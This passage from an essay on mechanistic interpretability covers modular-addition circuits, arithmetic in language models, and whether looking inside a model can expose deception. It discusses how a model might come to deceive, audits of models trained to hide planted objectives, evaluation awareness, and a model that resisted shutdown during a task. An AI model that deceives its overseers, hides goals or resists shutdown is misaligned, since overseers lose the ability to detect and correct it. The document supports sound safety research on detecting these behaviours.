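cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The ReLU cuts off the negative half of this wave, which introduces a component at double the frequency, cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). If each neuron contributes to the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), then over many neurons with evenly spread phases, everything else cancels and the sum is a multiple of the Pizza score. If the phases for a and b vary independently, the factor involving a − b averages out too, leaving exactly the Clock score. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that in trained networks the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, as this requires. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes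 the result as a majority vote among neurons.

Some networks do produce the pure Clock score. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks for addition modulo 31 in which adding Pizza terms improved the fit to the logits by at most 0.12 percentage points. For artificial Pizza logits, the improvement was 19 points. The Clock formula alone explains 81 per cent of the variance even in those artificial logits, so a good Clock fit is not enough to rule out Pizza logits.

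Most of Nanda's account therefore still holds. The network puts numbers on circles at a few frequencies and scores answers with cosines that peak together at a + b, though in some networks the score also has the Pizza factor. The ablation results and the three phases of training hold however the network combines the inputs. His account of the multiplication is in doubt. Nanda and colleagues had located that step only loosely, in the attention heads and neurons together. In the networks that later researchers examined, the neurons receive added waves rather than a sum that attention has already computed on a circle, and their ReLUs do the multiplying.

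### Other groups and multiplication

Addition modulo n is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, combined by doing one reordering after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices for a and b, and score c by how close the product is to the matrix for c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is again a cosine. Networks learned different sets of matrices depending on their random starting points. The general claim has held up less well than the work on addition. McCracken and colleagues recount that other researchers reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on subsets of the group.

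*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extended the rotation account to multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found every frequency in use and no evident pattern. Nguyen relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number. Multiplying 9 by 27 then means adding 2 and 3. After relabelling, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency each. The same parameters looked disorderly or simple depending on the mathematics used to analyse them. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence is less complete than for addition.

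### A soup of correlations?

Nanda worried that larger models might contain no such simplicity, only a "massive soup of statistical correlations". If they instead contained very clever algorithms, people could perhaps build simpler systems, close to human level, that they did understand, and use those to study the harder ones. This would not work if the models contained only correlations, because the simpler systems would have no algorithms to find.

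Arithmetic is a fair test of this because language models learn it from ordinary text rather than from a table of sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B), which added numbers from 0 to 99 with 77 to 98 per cent accuracy. All three represent numbers on a helix that combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line along which the numbers increase. Adding the angles for 47 and 35 gives a final digit of 2 on the circle of period 10, and 82 on the circle of period 100. The numbers 82 and 182 share a point on that larger circle but have different positions on the line.

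The two researchers tested the helix by activation patching. In GPT-J, inserting the real activations for the first number raised the right answer's logit by 8.3, inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.2, and inserting a general-purpose summary of the same size raised it by 6.1. They also found that attention heads in GPT-J bring the two helices to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the neurons combine the helices, which is the step in dispute for the small networks.

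Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had looked at two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a conclusion much closer to Nanda's fear. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B reads "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model gives the right answer, 158, because its logit receives the most of these small increases. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognisable pattern, and nearly half of the neurons that were important for each operation were important only for that operation.

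The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds when both numbers are odd could be reading the circle of period 2, and one that responds to a range of results could be reading the circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together. They also found that the helix explained less when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

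On this evidence, arithmetic in language models is messier than in Nanda's small network but can still be interpreted, because researchers can say what most of the important neurons respond to. Arithmetic is also a favourable case, because everyone knows what addition is, so researchers knew to look for final digits and ranges. Nguyen's multiplication network shows how much interpretation depends on that kind of knowledge. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows the equivalent of the discrete logarithm.

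### Learning science from a model

If networks do contain intelligible algorithms, people might learn something new from them. This is the hope behind Olah's microscope AI, the study of models that never act. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub (2019), gave an early account of it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah. Nanda liked the idea but thought it was "probably strictly easier" to have a system explain a scientific concept than to reverse-engineer the concept from its parameters.

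Chess is the best example in favour of dissection. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions associated with its choice of one plan over another. They kept those that carried information absent from human games and could help another AI system choose moves. They then showed positions illustrating the concepts behind these directions, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start, by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side.

 

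The grandmasters afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. But there were only four players, and they were compared with their own earlier results, so practice may account for some of the gain. Researchers selected the positions by dissecting the network, but the players learned from AlphaZero's moves, and no one wrote the concepts down as a theory. AlphaZero is also not a pure case of microscope AI, since it became worth studying by playing.

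Mathematics offers more support for Nanda's expectation. In 2026 AI systems produced written proofs that computers could check line by line, and a mathematician can read such a proof without knowing which features or circuits produced it. Mathematics is unusual, however, in allowing this kind of automatic check. People would have to test an AI system's explanation of a disease or a material by experiment.

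## Whether looking inside could expose a deceptive model

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Nanda described a way interpretability could make AI safer that he found "pretty compelling". Researchers can learn a lot about a model by choosing its inputs carefully and studying its outputs, but two models can produce the same outputs with different algorithms. An aligned model and a competent deceptive one might be such a pair. The aligned model behaves well because it has the goals its developers intended, while the deceptive one behaves well because that serves other goals, for instance by getting it released. A researcher who could read the models' computations might be able to tell them apart, even though behavioural tests can't.

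A dangerous model must behave differently from the aligned one in some situation, because a model that always behaved well would do no harm, whatever its goals. The difference might appear only when the model controls money or when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The argument requires only that developers fail to find or recreate those situations in testing. It therefore depends on whether the possible inputs are harder to search than the inside of the model.

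Nanda's evidence was the grokking network, in which a memorising solution and a generalising one both fit the training pairs. The analogy is limited because testing the network on new pairs is enough to tell those solutions apart. Looking inside revealed the rotation circuit before the network's answers to new pairs improved, but only because Nanda and colleagues already knew what the finished circuit looked like. An auditor looking for deception has no finished circuit to compare with, and a network that adds has no reason to hide its method. The Clock and Pizza networks are perhaps a closer parallel, since they give the same answers to every sum. Researchers found differences inside them but still disagree about whether the networks use two algorithms or one.

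### How a model might come to deceive

Docker asked how an AI would become deceptive. Nanda answered with three conditions from Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy. The system has advanced capabilities, meaning it matches or beats people in many important areas. It plans, meaning it has goals and can work out steps towards them. It also has strategic awareness, so it understands its own situation, for example that it is a language model and that a company is training it.

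These conditions are connected to deception by instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, power and autonomy, are useful for almost any goal. Unless its goals are exactly right, such a system has a reason to seek good ratings from its supervisors and to stop them from switching it off. Strategic awareness allows it to recognise that people control both the ratings and the off switch, and that deceiving them could help. Whether it succeeds depends on its capabilities.

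Nanda did not expect AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ever to deceive its operators, because it is trying to win at Go and he saw no way for it to become aware of the world beyond the board. Language models are different. ChatGPT gave a coherent answer when Nanda asked what it was, and when he asked it for code to train a model like itself, the code needed only a little editing. Planning is the more doubtful condition, and Nanda acknowledged that the argument assumes the system has goals at all.

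Nanda described success at catching a deceptive model as a matter of degree. He thought that in early 2023, many researchers working for months on a model like GPT-3 would have had "some shot of noticing deception", though not reliably. Better methods might allow reliable audits, and they would also help people who develop alignment techniques. For example, if a company trained a model not to lie and it stopped lying in tests, researchers who could examine the model's circuit for deception could check whether the training had weakened that circuit or had only taught the model to lie less obviously.

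Looking inside a model for deception is much easier if there is a compact circuit to examine, because mechanistic interpretability works best when a few components account for a behaviour and most of the model hardly matters. Nanda did not know whether behaviours were generally this localised or only the "somewhat cherry-picked" ones that researchers had studied. He thought it plausible that a model would represent something as important as a goal in a partly localised way, and suggested looking for circuits that are active in social situations.

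Nanda told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours about an encouraging later result. His student Andy Arditi found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely governs whether the model refuses a request. But developers deliberately train models to refuse, and a goal that arose by accident might not be represented as simply.

Nanda acknowledged that most of his argument supports interpretability of any kind. He favoured the mechanistic kind because he thought shallower methods made it too easy to fool oneself. He also cautioned that the work might help people make models "better and faster" without making them safer.

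Nanda placed interpretability mostly within prosaic alignment, the part of AI safety that asks how to align a human-level system built with present-day techniques. He thought prosaic alignment deserved by far the highest priority but did not want it to be the entire field. Much early work had modelled AI as an almost omnipotent agent that maximises expected utility, which he thought matched modern deep learning poorly. If everyone in the field had adopted that view, they could all have been wrong in the same way. Ideally, he wanted the field to have about three robust paradigms, plus many people trying to start their own.

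### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Because of superposition, a researcher who wants to find a goal in a model's activations first has to separate the overlapping features. The main attempt to do this is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run the model on a huge amount of text and save the activation vector h at one layer for every token. They then train a second, much simpler network to rebuild h from a list z of feature strengths:

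z = f(Ah + a)

ĥ = Bz + b

The matrices A and B and the offsets a and b are what training adjusts. The list z is much longer than h, commonly around 100,000 entries, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Each column of B is the direction for one feature. In one common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

where λ sets the price of using another feature. For the triangle of three arrows described earlier, the cheapest way to rebuild an input with one active feature is to use that feature's own arrow, so the autoencoder should recover all three. Nobody tells it what to look for. A researcher reads the texts on which a direction is active and tries to guess what it means.

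The autoencoder's training formula rewards sparsity, which doesn't always produce the concepts researchers want. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of the word "elephant", which should activate both an "elephant" feature and a "starts with E" feature. The autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by storing the information about the first letter in the "elephant" feature. The other feature then means "starts with E, but is not elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption. By the same mechanism, a feature that seemed to mean "deception" might be inactive during the kind of deception an auditor cared about.

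A linear probe is a simpler alternative. It computes a score w·h + c, with w and c fitted to labelled examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, including Nanda, compared the two methods in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

The task was to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful, even when a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safety training) disguises the request. The team used 4,046 training prompts and a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. For the hardest test, the team used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training prompts.

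They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the hardest test. A classifier using the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features it could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted that a few meaningful features would generalise better than the probe. The linear probe's own AUROC on the hardest test fell by 0.04 to 0.05 when they trained it on ĥ instead of h, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

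Smith and colleagues were unsure how much to conclude from their results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. The autoencoders had also helped improve the training data for the probe they were compared against. One feature revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the team removed this accidental clue before training the probe. But other groups had been getting similarly disappointing results, and the team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders.

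The comparison concerns what a user wants, which is easier to label than deception. Anyone can read a prompt and judge whether it is harmful. Nanda pointed out to 80,000 Hours that when a model says something false, it may be lying, mistaken or blindly following a rule of thumb. Researchers can't label the example without knowing which. A probe also finds only what someone has thought to look for, so it is poorly suited to discovering an unexpected goal.

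### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can get round the lack of labels by training a model to hide something they already know about. In 2025, a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged several other teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of model is made. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

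Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most of the teams found the objective and that a team using a sparse autoencoder won. That team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well, which suggests that luck and skill also mattered a lot. When other researchers had AI agents do the search, an autoencoder helped only if its training data included the invented documents. It may have helped mainly by searching for incriminating text. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its company might have no such text to find.

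In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a natural language autoencoder, which rebuilds activations as a sparse autoencoder does, but from a written description instead of a list of features. One copy of the model describes an activation vector in words, and another turns the words back into a vector. The two are trained to get close to the original vector, and the finished versions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. An AI agent with this tool could find the hidden objective even though the agent didn't have the invented documents and the tool wasn't trained on them. Sparse autoencoders did not help the agent do this. In a typical success with the new tool, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

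Success was still rare. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a post on a software company's blog, reports success in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and under 3 per cent without it. The descriptions also include invented details, such as the name of a particular Korean chronicle when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. A version of the tool trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor who chose that layer would probably have missed the objective.

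In a broader test, methods that don't look inside the model did better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained these models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

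Tools that read or changed activations did worse than that. On the easiest models, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Pushing activations in an "honesty" direction lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent.

These results fit the argument of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay criticising a list of Nanda's reasons for interpretability research. It argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially when countering deception. But Nanda's argument is about a model that shows no sign of deception in tests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that all their models displayed the planted behaviour in suitable situations, and some flattered users in ordinary conversation.

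Tests for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, come closer to that case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts from 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, descriptions of the model's activations indicated such awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The rate was 4 per cent in ordinary coding sessions (two of 50 transcripts), and both of those transcripts were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as expected if the measure tracks something real.

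This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal safety-relevant information that its outputs do not, but weaker evidence that an auditor would catch every case. On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

### How Nanda's expectations changed

Nanda had already given up on the strongest version of his hope before these results. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) criticised the argument that a deceptive model can fake its words but not its internal processes, so interpretability offers a path to highly reliable safeguards. He said he used to believe this, but now thought it held behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability couldn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against.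 Researchers also can't easily prove that deception is absent, because they may have missed it.

He recommended combining several imperfect defences instead, including interpretability and reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

That July he told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of "a medium big deal". He said that guaranteeing a network is not deceptive would be like guaranteeing that a person will never betray you. He also gave an example of how far simple methods can go. A model that was solving maths problems had resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read its chain of thought and found that the model was treating shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made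 clear that allowing shutdown mattered more, so the team never had to examine the model's activations.

At the end of 2025, Nanda's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team would choose problems that suited its skills and track progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real aim. It would try the simplest methods first and design new ones only when those failed.

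Defenders of more ambitious research object to judging it by near-term usefulness. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have supplied one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that proxy tasks select for methods that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, whose users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description.

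A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed a way around the problem of proving that deception is absent. Someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. This would be an advantage of full reverse engineering, but that is a long way off. Another reader replied that the best existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they address. The appeal to Newton and Darwin is a good reason to keep some people on basic research, but not to expect results before companies have to decide whether their models are safe to use.

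Companies already make such decisions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

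In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. They took on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, so they did not have the access described there, and they expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a company's report can test its reasoning, but they can't look inside the models to check whether the report has missed something.
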